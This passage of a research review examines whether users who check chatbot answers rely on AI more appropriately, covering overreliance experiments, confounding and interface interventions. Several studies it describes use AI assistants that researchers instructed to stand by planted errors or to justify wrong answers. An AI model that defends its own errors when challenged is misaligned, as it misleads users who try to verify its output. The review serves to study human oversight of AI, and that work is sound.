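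Low trust in chatbots was the strongest predictor of opening ordinary pages. Simply comparing heavy and light checkers would therefore also compare distrustful people with trusting ones, and distrust alone changes how often people reject an answer. Yazan and colleagues' model holds trust constant, which makes it more informative than a raw correlation. But they asked about trust only at the end, after six questions with a chatbot that was wrong half the time, which may have lowered it. People who trusted chatbots more were more likely to check by sending messages to the chatbot in the experiment. A measure that added messages and pages together would have hidden this difference.

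Reliance could also change while effort stayed the same. In the experiment, participants who saw a chatbot that used emojis and enthusiastic language agreed with its wrong answers more often than those who saw a neutral version (0.72, p = .030), but they didn't check significantly more or less. Yazan and colleagues emphasise that the effect was significant only for wrong answers, but the estimate for right answers was almost as large (0.66, p = .057), so the warm manner seems to have increased agreement in general.

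### What people did with the mouse and keyboard

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded in detail what people did between opening an answer and submitting one, which page counts reveal little about. They asked 77 people, recruited at two universities, to do three tasks with a version of GPT-4 into which they had deliberately put errors. Participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, then summarised a 700-word scientific article, and then planned a trip to Copenhagen. Each task took up to 15 minutes, and participants could also use a search engine on the same screen.

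The errors were plausible. In the article task, the model's summary changed 11 facts. For example, it had sneezing flush out cells instead of particulates. In the trip task, the model could give 20 false details, such as wrong admission prices. Liu and colleagues told the model to stand by its errors when challenged. They measured overreliance in these two tasks as the share of planted errors left in the participant's work. For the ranking task, they compared each participant's score with the model's help to their score on a similar task without it.

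The effort measure was a log of mouse movements, clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses. Liu and colleagues cut it into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds and used a clustering method to group windows in which people behaved alike. They kept 54 groups that met their tests of consistency. Of these, 18 went with significantly high or low overreliance and 36 with neither. From the groups they drew five patterns:

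| Behaviour | Higher overreliance | Lower overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Copying (trip) | 5–6 copies or pastes a minute, often whole paragraphs | 1–3 a minute, sometimes edited afterwards |
| Starting the task (article, trip) | No distinct pattern | Read the task page before turning to the model |
| Using the answer (ranking) | Went back to the model for each item | Read the model's answer, then ranked the items alone |
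| Editing (article) | Fast scrolling and long pastes | Small changes at precise places |
| Questioning (ranking) | Long pause, then typed and revised follow-up questions | No distinct pattern |

Several of these patterns describe reliance on the model more than checking. Someone who pastes a whole paragraph with three planted errors into a travel plan has already accepted the errors, unless they edit the text later. Heavy pasting is therefore linked to overreliance partly because of how overreliance is measured. Reading the task first is more interesting because it happens before the person has accepted anything. Participants with low overreliance described forming their own outline and then using the model's text to fill it in. They had something to compare the model's answer with, as do people in the judge-advisor design who record their own answer first.

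The last pattern most clearly links effort with a worse outcome. Some participants paused, doubted the ranking and challenged the model, asking, for example, "But there is no air on the moon?" They then accepted its reply. One reported discussing their disagreement with the model until it convinced them. This would count as engagement on every measure in the log. The pattern involved only nine participants, though, and the model had been instructed never to admit a mistake. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, where messages had a slight positive association with accuracy, the chatbot could search the web before replying to a follow-up, which may have made follow-ups better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

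Liu and colleagues don't report a correlation between a person's total effort and their overreliance, so their results can't be compared with the coefficients above. The evidence is also thin. Each pattern comes from one or two of the three tasks and from 9 to 36 people, and the paper gives slightly different counts for the same pattern. Every window is assigned the participant's single score for the whole task, and neighbouring windows share most of their content, so a few people can make up much of a group. Liu and colleagues say they have too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance from behaviour.

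In the article and trip tasks, the outcome counted only the planted errors left in the participant's work, so nobody could lose points by discarding something correct. The ranking task compared scores with and without the model, but the model's ranking was deliberately wrong, so this task didn't test whether people accept good advice either. The behaviours associated with low overreliance may reflect an ability to tell correct output from incorrect output, scepticism, or a preference for doing the work oneself.

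### Time spent on explanations

Researchers often treat a long time spent on an AI's explanation as a sign of scrutiny. In *Passing the Buck to AI*, Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) asked whether this time depends on how a person usually makes decisions. Their 810 volunteers judged whether ten statements about nutrition, such as "pregnant women should eat for two", were fact or myth. For each statement, they could decide alone, open ChatGPT's verdict, or open the verdict and then its explanation. The verdicts were right for six statements and wrong for four.

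A questionnaire scored the volunteers on three decision styles: vigilance (gathering and weighing information before deciding), buckpassing (leaving decisions to others) and hypervigilance (deciding in a hurried and anxious way). The study measured effort as the time between opening an explanation and giving a final answer, which averaged 14 seconds. Each extra point of vigilance, on a scale from 0 to 12, was associated with spending 0.53 seconds more, and each extra point of buckpassing, on a scale of the same length, with spending 0.40 seconds less. Hypervigilance had no significant association with time.

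These differences are small. Someone whose vigilance is one standard deviation above average would spend about 1.2 seconds longer on an explanation. Decision style, age, education, nutrition knowledge and opinion of AI together accounted for 2.3 percent of the variation in reading time. The largest difference was in self-rated nutrition knowledge, with people who rated theirs below average taking about four seconds longer than those who rated it above average. People may take longer to read because they are evaluating the explanation carefully or because they find the subject difficult.

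The extra seconds of reading did not visibly improve accuracy. Mei and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between the decision styles. People high in buckpassing judged 68 percent of statements correctly, and people low in it 71 percent. This evidence is indirect because it compares styles rather than long and short readings, and an extra second or two would have to help a lot to show up in the score. Still, the result does not support using reading time as a measure of good reliance.

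Mei and colleagues also compared accuracy on statements where people opened the AI's verdict with accuracy on statements where they didn't:

| | Opened the verdict | Did not open it |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 90% correct | 84% correct |
| AI wrong | 23% correct | 57% correct |

Opening the AI's verdict takes a click, which some logs would record as engagement. Opening it was associated with a 6-point advantage when the AI was right and a 34-point disadvantage when it was wrong. Part of that gap must come from who opened the verdict and when, since people are more likely to ask for help with statements they can't judge themselves. People who rated their nutrition knowledge as average or lower did open it more often.

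Because there were only two possible answers, the table also shows how often people who opened the verdict rejected it. They rejected 23 percent of the wrong verdicts (h) and 10 percent of the right ones (f), a ratio of 2.3. When the AI is right 60 percent of the time, this ratio must be above 1.5 for people to do better than they would by accepting every verdict. If 60 percent of the verdicts they opened were right, they would score about 63 percent, compared with 60 percent for accepting every verdict. They could tell right verdicts from wrong ones to some extent, but they rarely rejected any, and they accepted more than three-quarters of the wrong ones.

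The people who didn't open the verdict still agreed with it 67 percent of the time. If the experiment had shown the verdict to everyone and counted agreement as reliance, much of that agreement would have been coincidence.

### Evidence use and the wider literature

People can also check an AI's verdict by reading the material it was based on. In the fact-checking study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, using the evidence was associated with lower self-reported reliance on the AI, and using the explanations with higher reliance. This doesn't show that reading evidence makes people more careful, because self-reports match behaviour only loosely and lower reliance is an improvement only when the rejected verdicts are wrong. Someone who misunderstands the evidence and rejects a correct verdict would also report low reliance.

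People's attitudes could also explain the association. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people with little trust in chatbots were much more likely to go to ordinary web pages, and the people who read the evidence may have been similarly distrustful. Both results fit the idea that distrust makes people more likely to consult outside material and less willing to accept an answer, whatever that material contains.

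A wider search for studies that link checking to its results would be limited because researchers often don't record whether people tried to check. Blanchard and colleagues classified 18 studies of how people handle AI errors. All 18 examined reliance, six examined verification and two examined scepticism. Even those six often recorded only whether people accepted or corrected the AI's output. Blanchard and colleagues point out that researchers then infer checking from the change in reliance. For instance, if people accept fewer wrong answers when the AI cites a source, they may have opened the source, or they may have become suspicious because it looked weak. Researchers can't tell which happened from the final decision alone.

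One study in their classification, by Pak and colleagues, measured signal-detection sensitivity and bias, which separate the ability to tell correct output from incorrect output and a general scepticism towards all output. That study is not among the six that examined verification. The study by Liu and colleagues is, but it did not measure how people treated correct output.

None of the experiments described above could report a correlation between an effort measure and RAIR or RSR, because they didn't record a first answer to the same question before the AI's advice appeared. The review by Raees and Papangelis points to the same gap in the wider literature, though there may be individual exceptions. The kind of evidence needed to show whether people who check more have a higher RAIR and RSR is therefore currently lacking.

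### Which kinds of effort predict which outcomes

Sorting the results by outcome separates behaviours that a single effort score would combine.

| Kind of effort | Catching wrong answers | Accepting right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the task first; editing AI text closely | Fewer planted errors kept | Not measured |
| Opening other AI sources | No clear association | More accepted |
| Opening ordinary web pages | No clear association | No clear association |
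| Sending messages to the chatbot | No clear association with one chatbot; higher overreliance in a small group with another | No clear association |
| Spending longer on explanations | Not compared directly | Not compared directly |
| Using the underlying evidence | Unknown; lower self-reported reliance | Unknown; lower self-reported reliance |

Reading the task first is the best candidate for predicting whether people catch errors, because close editing partly consists of catching them. It is also the behaviour least likely to be included in a count of checks, because it involves no outside source and happens before the AI has produced anything to check. The evidence for it comes from about three dozen people at most, in two tasks where rejecting everything would have earned a perfect score.

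Opening other AI sources is the only type of effort in the table significantly linked to accepting right answers, and that link may reflect the kind of people who open them. Opening ordinary web pages predicted neither outcome, but the questions were ones where the most common misleading search result was also the chatbot's wrong answer. Messages had a small association with accuracy only when right and wrong answers were combined, so it is unclear whether they helped people catch errors, accept good answers or do both.

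## Does checking improve reliance, or does doubt cause the checking?

People choose which answers to check, and their reasons for choosing can affect whether they end up right. Yazan and colleagues, for example, randomized which answers the chatbot got wrong, but their participants chose which ones to check. Checking may therefore correlate with accuracy because people check answers they doubt or find difficult, rather than because checking affects the outcome.

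### Four sources of a misleading correlation

Doubt makes people look for more information. In a colour-judgment experiment, *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making* found that people asked to see the colours again more often in conditions where they were less confident, even after accounting for their accuracy and speed. *Information search under uncertainty across transdiagnostic psychopathology and healthy ageing* cites several other studies with the same pattern. But doubt also makes people readier to reject an answer, whatever they find when they check. Even useless checks would then seem to help people catch wrong answers and to mislead them into rejecting right ones, because people would reject more of the answers they had checked.

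Difficulty has a simpler effect. Hard questions attract checks and also cause mistakes, so checking looks less useful than it is.

Differences between people often have the opposite effect. Some people who check more also know more or try harder, which makes checking look more useful than it is. Knowledge doesn't always increase checking, though. In an experiment on diagnosing diseases, reported in *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, people with a little relevant knowledge asked for further information less often than those with none (by 15 percentage points) and those with more (by 22 points).

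How long people check can also depend on what they find. If Ruth opens her phone's warranty and it agrees with the chatbot, she will probably stop. If it contradicts the chatbot by excluding liquid damage, she may open two more pages to make sure. A log would show that she checked a lot and caught the error, but she opened the extra pages after finding the evidence. When the AI is right, a source that contradicts it is usually wrong, so long checks will tend to occur when people wrongly reject its answer.

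The table shows how each of these would usually distort the apparent benefit of checking.

| Source of the correlation | When the AI is wrong | When the AI is right |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt prompts checking | Overstated | Understated |
| Hard questions prompt checking and cause mistakes | Understated | Understated |
| Some people check more and know more | Overstated | Overstated |
| A contradiction prolongs the check | Overstated | Understated |

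An experiment in which the AI is always wrong could easily overstate the effect of checking, because difficulty is the only factor that makes the effect look smaller. When the AI is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, the net bias depends on how often it is right and which of these factors is strongest.

### How helpful checks can look harmful

Suppose someone completes 100 tasks with an AI's help, 60 of them easy and 40 hard. They check 20 percent of the easy tasks and 80 percent of the hard ones.

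| Tasks | Checked | Right when checked | Unchecked | Right when unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 12 | 97% | 48 | 95% |
| Hard | 32 | 65% | 8 | 50% |
| All | 44 | 73.7% | 56 | 88.6% |

Checking goes with higher accuracy on both kinds of task, by 2 points on the easy ones and 15 on the hard ones. Over all 100 tasks, though, the checked ones are right about 15 points less often. The totals are

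checked: (12 × 0.97 + 32 × 0.65) ÷ 44 = 73.7%

unchecked: (48 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.50) ÷ 56 = 88.6%

Nearly three-quarters of the checked tasks are hard, compared with one in seven of the unchecked tasks, so the bottom row reverses the pattern in the rows above it. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. If checking causes the differences within each row, this person would get 77 percent of tasks right by checking nothing and 84.2 percent by checking everything, yet a researcher who saw only the bottom row might advise them to stop checking.

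Medical researchers face the same problem when they compare patients who received a drug with patients who didn't. *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked* calls it confounding by indication, which occurs when the reason for prescribing a drug, such as the severity of a disease, is associated with the outcome. In *When do confounding by indication and inadequate risk adjustment bias critical care studies?*, Sjoding, Luo and colleagues (2015) simulated studies of critically ill patients because doctors may treat sicker patients differently, which can make a treatment look ineffective or even harmful.

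### Longer conversations and worse answers

Something similar may have happened in an experiment on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, gave people an unreliable AI assistant, much weaker than current ones, and let them question it freely. One group answered 100 multiple-choice exam questions, and another had five minutes for each of 100 questions about stories of around 5,000 words. The results cover four people per group, because the researchers excluded one person from each who did far better than the others without help.

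On the exam questions, participants averaged 57.2 percent alone and 75.4 percent with the assistant. The assistant alone scored 57.2 percent when asked directly and 65.6 percent with the best prompting method. Participants reported that cross-examining the assistant helped, for instance by asking about each option in a new conversation. This seems to be a clear case of effortful checking improving results.

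In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the conversations and a replication that Bowman and colleagues supplied, comparing how many messages participants sent before right and wrong answers.

| Task and dataset | Average messages, right answers | Average messages, wrong answers | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, original | 4.52 | 5.60 | .013 |
| Exam questions, replication | 3.61 | 5.80 | below .001 |
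| Stories, original | 4.53 | 4.54 | .968 |
| Stories, replication | 4.35 | 4.59 | .159 |

On the exam questions, people who sent more than one message were less likely to answer correctly, both in the original data (p = .042) and in the replication (p = .012). Accuracy was also lower when they restarted the conversation at least once, although participants recommended restarting. The story questions showed no significant link in either dataset.

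Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants answered a question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the assistant. If so, correct answers would be more common in short conversations because people who already knew the answer had no need for a long conversation.

A rough calculation supports part of this explanation. With four options per question, someone who knows about 43 percent of the answers and guesses the rest will score 57.2 percent. If they accept the assistant's answer instead of guessing, and it is right on 57.2 percent of those questions, their score rises to 75.6 percent, almost exactly what participants achieved. This probably overstates the gain from deference, because questions that people can't answer are probably harder for the assistant too. Even so, deference could account for much of the gain, without any skill at spotting the assistant's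 errors. The same calculation gives about 72 percent for the story questions, where participants actually reached 76.8 percent, so something else probably helped them there. Some participants reported asking the assistant for quotations, which they could look up in the story.

But the explanation doesn't account for the long conversations. Participants would need no messages if they knew the answer and only one if they simply deferred, yet they sent an average of about four even before right answers. They may have continued because the question was hard for both them and the assistant, or because the assistant contradicted itself. In either case, the difficulty would have caused both the long conversation and the wrong answer.

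In another experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four two-option questions each, on medicine, two areas of law and the invented language Lojban. Few participants could know the answers, and their first guesses were right only 55 percent of the time. If prior knowledge explains why short conversations went with right answers, as they suggest, that pattern should disappear here, and it did. Participants working with the assistant also no longer did better than the assistant alone. They were right 71 percent of the time after talking to it, while its direct answers were right 75 percent of the time.

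This result fits the explanation, but the new experiment differed in other ways. It used a different assistant, and participants had to commit to a first answer before the conversation. Bowman and colleagues had also revealed the right answer after every question, so their participants could learn what the assistant was good at.

The statistical evidence in the reanalysis is weaker than the p-values suggest, because the tests treat about 400 answers as independent when they came from four people answering the same 100 questions. A better test would compare the four people's conversations about the same question, but Recchia and colleagues don't report one. Bowman and colleagues mention that conversation length varied only modestly between participants, so the pattern is unlikely to come from one person who was both slow and inaccurate.

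### What makes people check

People say they are most likely to check factual claims and answers that matter. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 people, mostly students who used chatbots often. When asked what they always verify, 68 percent chose facts, 52 percent numbers, 48 percent work-related output and 37 percent creative ideas.

The importance of a decision also affects how far people trust an answer. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, about plausible but false output from chatbots. About 11 percent described deliberately adjusting their trust to the situation. One participant relied heavily on ChatGPT for purchases and everyday questions but would never trust it on important, complex questions outside their own knowledge. High stakes could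 distort the correlation between checking and appropriate reliance in either direction, because important questions may be harder, but people may also take more care over them in ways that logs don't record.

Many people notice an error because the answer looks bad. About two-thirds of Ryser and colleagues' participants had noticed false output. Of those, 58 percent named poor quality as the main sign, and another 5 percent mentioned intuition or common sense. They could only describe errors they had noticed, and a fluent, plausible error would give them less reason to look further. People who check only when an answer looks wrong will tend to miss such errors, however thoroughly they check.

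Some people also decide how much to check based on how confident the AI seems. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight users about possible confidence labels for chatbot answers. One said a label would help decide "how much research I should put in myself". Another took high confidence to mean the system had already checked the answer. If such labels were accurate, people who followed them would mostly check the answers most likely to be wrong, so checking would be associated with errors even if every check helped. Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 AI users in the United States. Most verified answers at least sometimes, but mainly by searching elsewhere or inspecting sources, and they relied less on confidence information from the AI.

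Pyae's survey seems to be evidence against doubt causing checking. Agreement with the statement "I generally trust the chatbot's answers" barely correlated with reported double-checking (0.01, with a 95 percent interval from −0.15 to 0.17). After Pyae removed five people who had given the same response to every item, the correlation was −0.12, which was still not significant. But someone who trusts a chatbot in general may still doubt a particular answer. The survey also used only one question to measure each attitude or habit. In the logs from Yazan and colleagues, distrust was associated with opening more web pages.

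Users may also check less when the AI produces something that looks finished. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in January 2026. An automated classifier recorded which of 11 behaviours occurred in each conversation. In about 12 percent of them, Claude produced an "artifact", such as a document, an app or a piece of code. The table shows how these conversations differed from the others.

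| User behaviour | Difference when there was an artifact |
|---|---|
| Clarifying the goal | +14.7 points |
| Specifying a format | +14.5 points |
| Identifying missing context | −5.2 points |
| Checking facts | −3.7 points |
| Questioning the reasoning | −3.1 points |

Anthropic suggests that polished work may not seem to need questioning. But the index compares conversations with and without artifacts, not polished and rough versions of the same work. Anthropic adds that facts may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing an interface, and that users may test the result elsewhere, for instance by running the code. The index doesn't record whether Claude's output was correct, so it can't show whether less checking led users to accept more errors.

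The index also found that users were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning in conversations where they refined their work over several exchanges. Anthropic recommends continuing the conversation and asking follow-up questions, but it describes its findings as correlational. A user who questions an answer has to send another message, so some of these conversations may have continued because the user already had doubts. The figure doesn't show that persuading people to continue would make them more critical.

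### Comparing similar people and questions

Researchers can remove some of this confounding by giving each question and each person their own baseline in the statistical model. With a baseline for each question, the model compares people who checked that question with people who didn't. In the example with 100 tasks, this would show the gains of 2 and 15 points that don't appear in the totals. With a baseline for each person, the model compares the questions someone checked with the ones they didn't, which removes the effect of stable differences between people in knowledge, diligence and scepticism.

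These baselines can't capture a person's doubt about one particular answer. Suppose Omar used to sell phones, so a warranty question that is hard for most people is easy for him, although he finds other questions as hard as they do. He gets it right without checking. Neither the question's average difficulty nor Omar's average knowledge explains his success, so it may lower the model's estimate of the benefit of checking. The within-person results from Yazan and colleagues have the same limit.

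After people read the AI's answer but before they can investigate it, researchers could ask them how likely it is to be right, and then compare checked and unchecked answers that people doubted equally. In a further experiment, Recchia and colleagues collected this probability before participants researched the answer online. But they asked participants to spend about 20 minutes researching every question, so the experiment wasn't designed to compare checked and unchecked answers. Asking for a probability could also make people more doubtful, and two people who both say 70 percent may have different reasons.

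Randomising which answers the AI gets wrong lets researchers separate the effect of a wrong answer from the effect of a difficult question, since the AI's errors would otherwise tend to fall on hard questions. But it does not randomise which answers people check. They will still check the wrong answers that look suspicious to them, and they might have rejected those without checking.

### Encouraging people to check at random

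To randomise part of the checking itself, researchers can encourage a randomly chosen group to check and leave the other group alone. Some people will ignore the encouragement, and some in the other group will check anyway. Comparing those who checked with those who didn't would therefore bring the old confounding back. Researchers should compare the two whole groups instead:

effect per induced check = difference in accuracy ÷ difference in checking rate

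Suppose encouragement raises checking from 30 to 70 percent and accuracy from 70 to 74 percent. The effect of checking is then 4 ÷ 0.40 = 10 percentage points of accuracy in the cases where people checked because they were encouraged to.

The reasoning is easiest to follow with 1,000 people in each group, each answering one question. About 300 people in each group would check with or without encouragement, and about 300 would never check. The encouragement makes no difference to whether these people check, so it shouldn't change their accuracy. The remaining 400 check only if someone encourages them. The encouraged group gives 40 more right answers, and all 40 must come from these 400 people, which is a gain of 10 points. (This assumes that encouragement doesn't put anyone off checking.)

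This is an instrumental-variable method, which *Pharmacoepidemiology unpacked* lists among the partial remedies for unmeasured confounders. The result applies only to people whose behaviour the encouragement changes. They may be worse at checking than people who check without being told, and better than people who ignore the advice.

The estimate is also imprecise, because dividing by the difference in checking widens the interval. With 1,000 people per group, the 95 percent interval for the accuracy gain would be about 0 to 8 points, so the interval for the effect per check would be about 0 to 20 points. A weaker prompt that raised checking by only 10 points would make the interval four times as wide.

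The method works only if the encouragement affects accuracy solely through checking. A message such as "This AI makes mistakes, so check its answers" could easily break that condition by making people more sceptical. Suppose checks are useless, but the message makes people more willing to reject any answer. Each question has two options, and the AI is right half the time.

| Group | Wrong answers rejected (h) | Right answers rejected (f) | Accuracy |
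|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 45% | 5% | 70% |
| Message | 57% | 9% | 74% |

Discrimination is the same in both groups (d′ is about 1.52), but accuracy still rises by 4 points because the people without the message were accepting too many answers from a poor AI. If the message also raises checking from 30 to 70 percent, the formula again gives a benefit of 10 points per induced check, although the checks did nothing. If the AI were right 95 percent of the time and the rejection rates stayed the same, accuracy would fall from 92.5 to 89.3 percent, and the formula would give a loss of 8 points per induced check.

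Applying the formula separately to right and wrong AI answers can reveal the problem. In the first example, the formula gives a gain of 30 points per check when the AI is wrong and a loss of 10 when it is right. Opposite signs again suggest scepticism, though misleading sources could also cause them. Researchers could add a third group that sees a warning about AI mistakes but no suggestion to check. If that group's accuracy also rises, the warning probably accounts for at least some of the gain.

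Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, studied news articles instead of AI answers. They encouraged a random group to search online before judging whether articles were true, and their analysis gave each article its own baseline. The encouraged group was 5.7 percentage points more likely to believe false articles. Scepticism can't easily explain this result, because it would have made people believe fewer false articles. The 5.7 points are the effect of encouraging people to search, not of searching itself. If encouragement had raised searching by 50 percentage points, for instance, the effect would be 11.4 points per induced search (5.7 ÷ 0.5).

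Calculating that effect requires equally good records of searching in both groups, which can be hard to obtain. In a later experiment, Aslett and colleagues required one group to search and used browser extensions to record both groups' browsing. They obtained browsing data for 73 percent of that group's judgments of false articles and 91 percent of the other group's, probably because the two groups used different versions of the extension.

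## What happens when people are made to check, or checking is made easier?

Experiments that push people to check AI advice, or make checking easier, have mostly changed how readily people accept the advice. Few have clearly improved how well people tell right advice from wrong. Because researchers assign these changes at random, the results avoid much of the confounding in ordinary correlations. But most of these experiments establish only one of the two things needed to interpret them: whether people checked more, and whether they rejected a larger share of the wrong advice (h) without also rejecting a larger share of the right advice (f).

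### Warnings about errors and responsibility

*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a warning makes people check an AI system's ratings of job applicants. The 93 participants, mostly psychology students, chose the best five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, with up to ten minutes per job. A dashboard rated each applicant's suitability. For each job, it overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose academic title it had missed.

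Participants could click from the ratings to an overview of each applicant, then to details of their education, abilities and personality, and finally to a transcript of their conversation with a chatbot. They could discover the planted errors only in the overviews and details. One group received basic instructions. A second group also read that similar systems had made errors and that it was essential to verify the ratings. A third read that data-protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain it afterwards.

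| First job | Basic instructions | Error warning | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds on overviews | 234 | 121 | 207 |
| Seconds on details | 48 | 74 | 55 |
| Detail pages visited | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Right applicants chosen, out of 5 | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |

The only significant difference in the table is that the warned group visited detail pages more often than the group with basic instructions (p = .03). The warned group spent less time on the overviews and details combined, so total time alone would have suggested that they checked less. But the 121 seconds may be unreliable, because the warned group spent half as long on the overviews as the basic group despite visiting slightly more of them and clicking on them more often. A simple test on the published averages also gives a p of about .01 for that difference, whereas Kupfer and colleagues report no significant difference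 in time.

For the second job, the significant increase was in time spent on the chatbot transcripts, which averaged 32 seconds in the warned group and 15 seconds in the basic group (p = .04). The warned group checked more, but the transcripts could not reveal the planted errors. They chose 4.39 right applicants on average, compared with 4.46 for the basic group.

Across all participants, people who visited more detail pages chose more of the right applicants, with a correlation of 0.49 for the first job. If that correlation were entirely causal, the warned group's seven extra pages should have raised its average score by about 0.25. The group scored 0.29 higher, but the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.11 to 0.69, so the result is consistent with extra checking having either its full expected benefit or none. The task was also easy. Every group averaged more than four out of five,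 which left little room for improvement.

One advantage of the scoring is that nobody could do well by being suspicious of every applicant, since everyone had to choose exactly five. A larger version of this experiment, with harder choices, could show whether a warning helps people tell which applicants deserve suspicion.

Telling people they were responsible had no significant effect on their checking or their choices, although they reported feeling more responsible. Kupfer and colleagues suggest that people in experiments already expect someone to evaluate them, so the instruction may have added little.

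Studies of chatbots also offer little evidence that general warnings help. Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used diagnostic advice. In another trial, by Spearing and colleagues, interventions that drew attention to the source made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims. Descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail seem more promising. Cabrera and colleagues found that these descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on AI more appropriately in three kinds of task.

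### Making people think before they accept

Designers can make it harder to accept AI advice quickly by adding features called cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three of them in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). People had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for the suggestion to appear, or ask for it. The task was to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal and replace it with one that had less carbohydrate and a similar taste.

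Participants given these features overrelied on the AI less than participants who saw its suggestions with simple explanations. The features helped most among people with a high need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. People also tended to like and trust a design less when they performed better with it, which could discourage companies from adopting the more effective designs.

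Less overreliance means that h rose, but f could have risen too. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) summarises the research on such features as showing less overreliance but no improvement in appropriate reliance. The reanalysis by Guo and colleagues also found no gain in discrimination among people who made their own prediction first. When the interface imposes a delay, time spent can't measure checking, because everyone has to wait whether or not they check.

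In a more recent experiment, reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to judge from witness testimony whether the defendant's probability of guilt was high, medium or low in each of three criminal cases. A fictitious AI system rated the probability as high or low, and its rating contradicted the testimony in the third case. Half the participants gave their own judgment before seeing the AI's rating, then confirmed or changed that rating. The other half confirmed or changed the AI's rating first, then gave their own judgment.

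| | Judged first | Saw the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: own judgment was right | 66% | 37% |
| AI wrong: right after confirming or changing its rating | 43% | 34% |
| AI wrong: confirmed its rating | 14% | 20% |
| AI right: own judgment was right in both cases | 35% | 63% |

Of the 150 participants, 25 confirmed the AI's wrong rating and 58 changed it to the right one. The other 67 must have chosen "medium", the only remaining option, which means they rejected the wrong answer without fully overruling it. A study that counted only acceptances of wrong advice would have missed this, and participants would have seemed better at resisting bad advice than they were.

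Judging first greatly improved people's own judgments when the AI was wrong, but most of the advantage disappeared once they saw the AI's rating. Of the 74 people who judged first, 49 were right before seeing the rating and 32 were right afterwards, so at least 17 gave up a right answer and the group's RSR was at most 0.65. After seeing the rating, 43 percent of this group were right, against 34 percent of the other group, and the difference was not significant (p = .256).

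When the AI was right, people who had seen its rating first were much more likely to judge both cases correctly (last row of the table). Seeing the rating first pulled people's judgments towards it whether it was right or wrong. Hiding it at first therefore reduced the AI's influence, but this doesn't show that people could tell its good ratings from its bad ones.

Agudo and colleagues repeated the experiment with 260 people, nine cases and clearer testimony. The AI's wrong ratings again distorted people's own judgments. On a scale from 0 to 100, those who saw the AI's rating first gave innocent defendants an average guilt rating of 28, compared with 18 for those who judged first. Correct ratings no longer made a significant difference, perhaps because the cases were easy. Once both groups had seen the AI's ratings, they did about equally badly on the three cases it had rated wrongly. Only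 31 percent of those who judged first got all three right, compared with 30 percent of those who saw the AI's rating first.

The researchers suggest that people should decide first, with AI as a second opinion, and that a third party should examine any disagreement. The third party matters because even when participants judged first, seeing the AI's rating afterward made them less accurate when it was wrong. The experiments didn't measure whether anyone reread the testimony, so they can't show whether judging first led to more checking.

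### Making an answer cheaper to check

Forcing people to think adds effort. Another approach is to make useful checks easier. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the explanation made an error easy to see. Blanchard and colleagues classify that work as a study of reliance, not verification, so the claim that people checked more is an inference from the participants' decisions.

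Fok and Weld, as summarised by Zhu and colleagues, argue that explanations rarely help a person and an AI together outperform either one alone because most explanations don't let the person verify the answer. A line drawn through a maze makes this possible, because anyone can see whether it crosses a wall. If an AI recommends a job applicant for "strong leadership potential", its explanation gives the recruiter nothing to test. On this account, designers should ask what errors the explanation could help a reader find in the answer. Knowing how the system works may not help the reader find them.

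The account implies that an explanation can still fail even when it can be checked, because the reader has to check it. It also implies that supplying evidence should work better than supplying arguments. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea by giving 162 people answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles on threatened animals. On average, 30 percent of the answers were wrong. One group could consult the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third saw an explanation written by a language model.

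The explanations were a poor check by design. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was right or wrong, but they had instructed the model to justify the answer. It still sometimes pointed out when an answer was wrong.

The first two rows of the table are averages that Irons and colleagues report. The last two are calculated from their figures for accuracy and acceptance, assuming that exactly 30 percent of the answers were wrong.

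| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 46 | 33 | 25 |
| Overall accuracy | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| Wrong answers rejected (h) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Right answers rejected (f) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy (p = .08), but they made very different mistakes. Out of 100 answers, people with the AI explanations would accept about 18 wrong answers and reject one right answer, while people with the three paragraphs would accept about 6 wrong answers and reject 11 right ones. The explanations would be a much worse choice for a medical dataset, where an undetected error could affect treatment.

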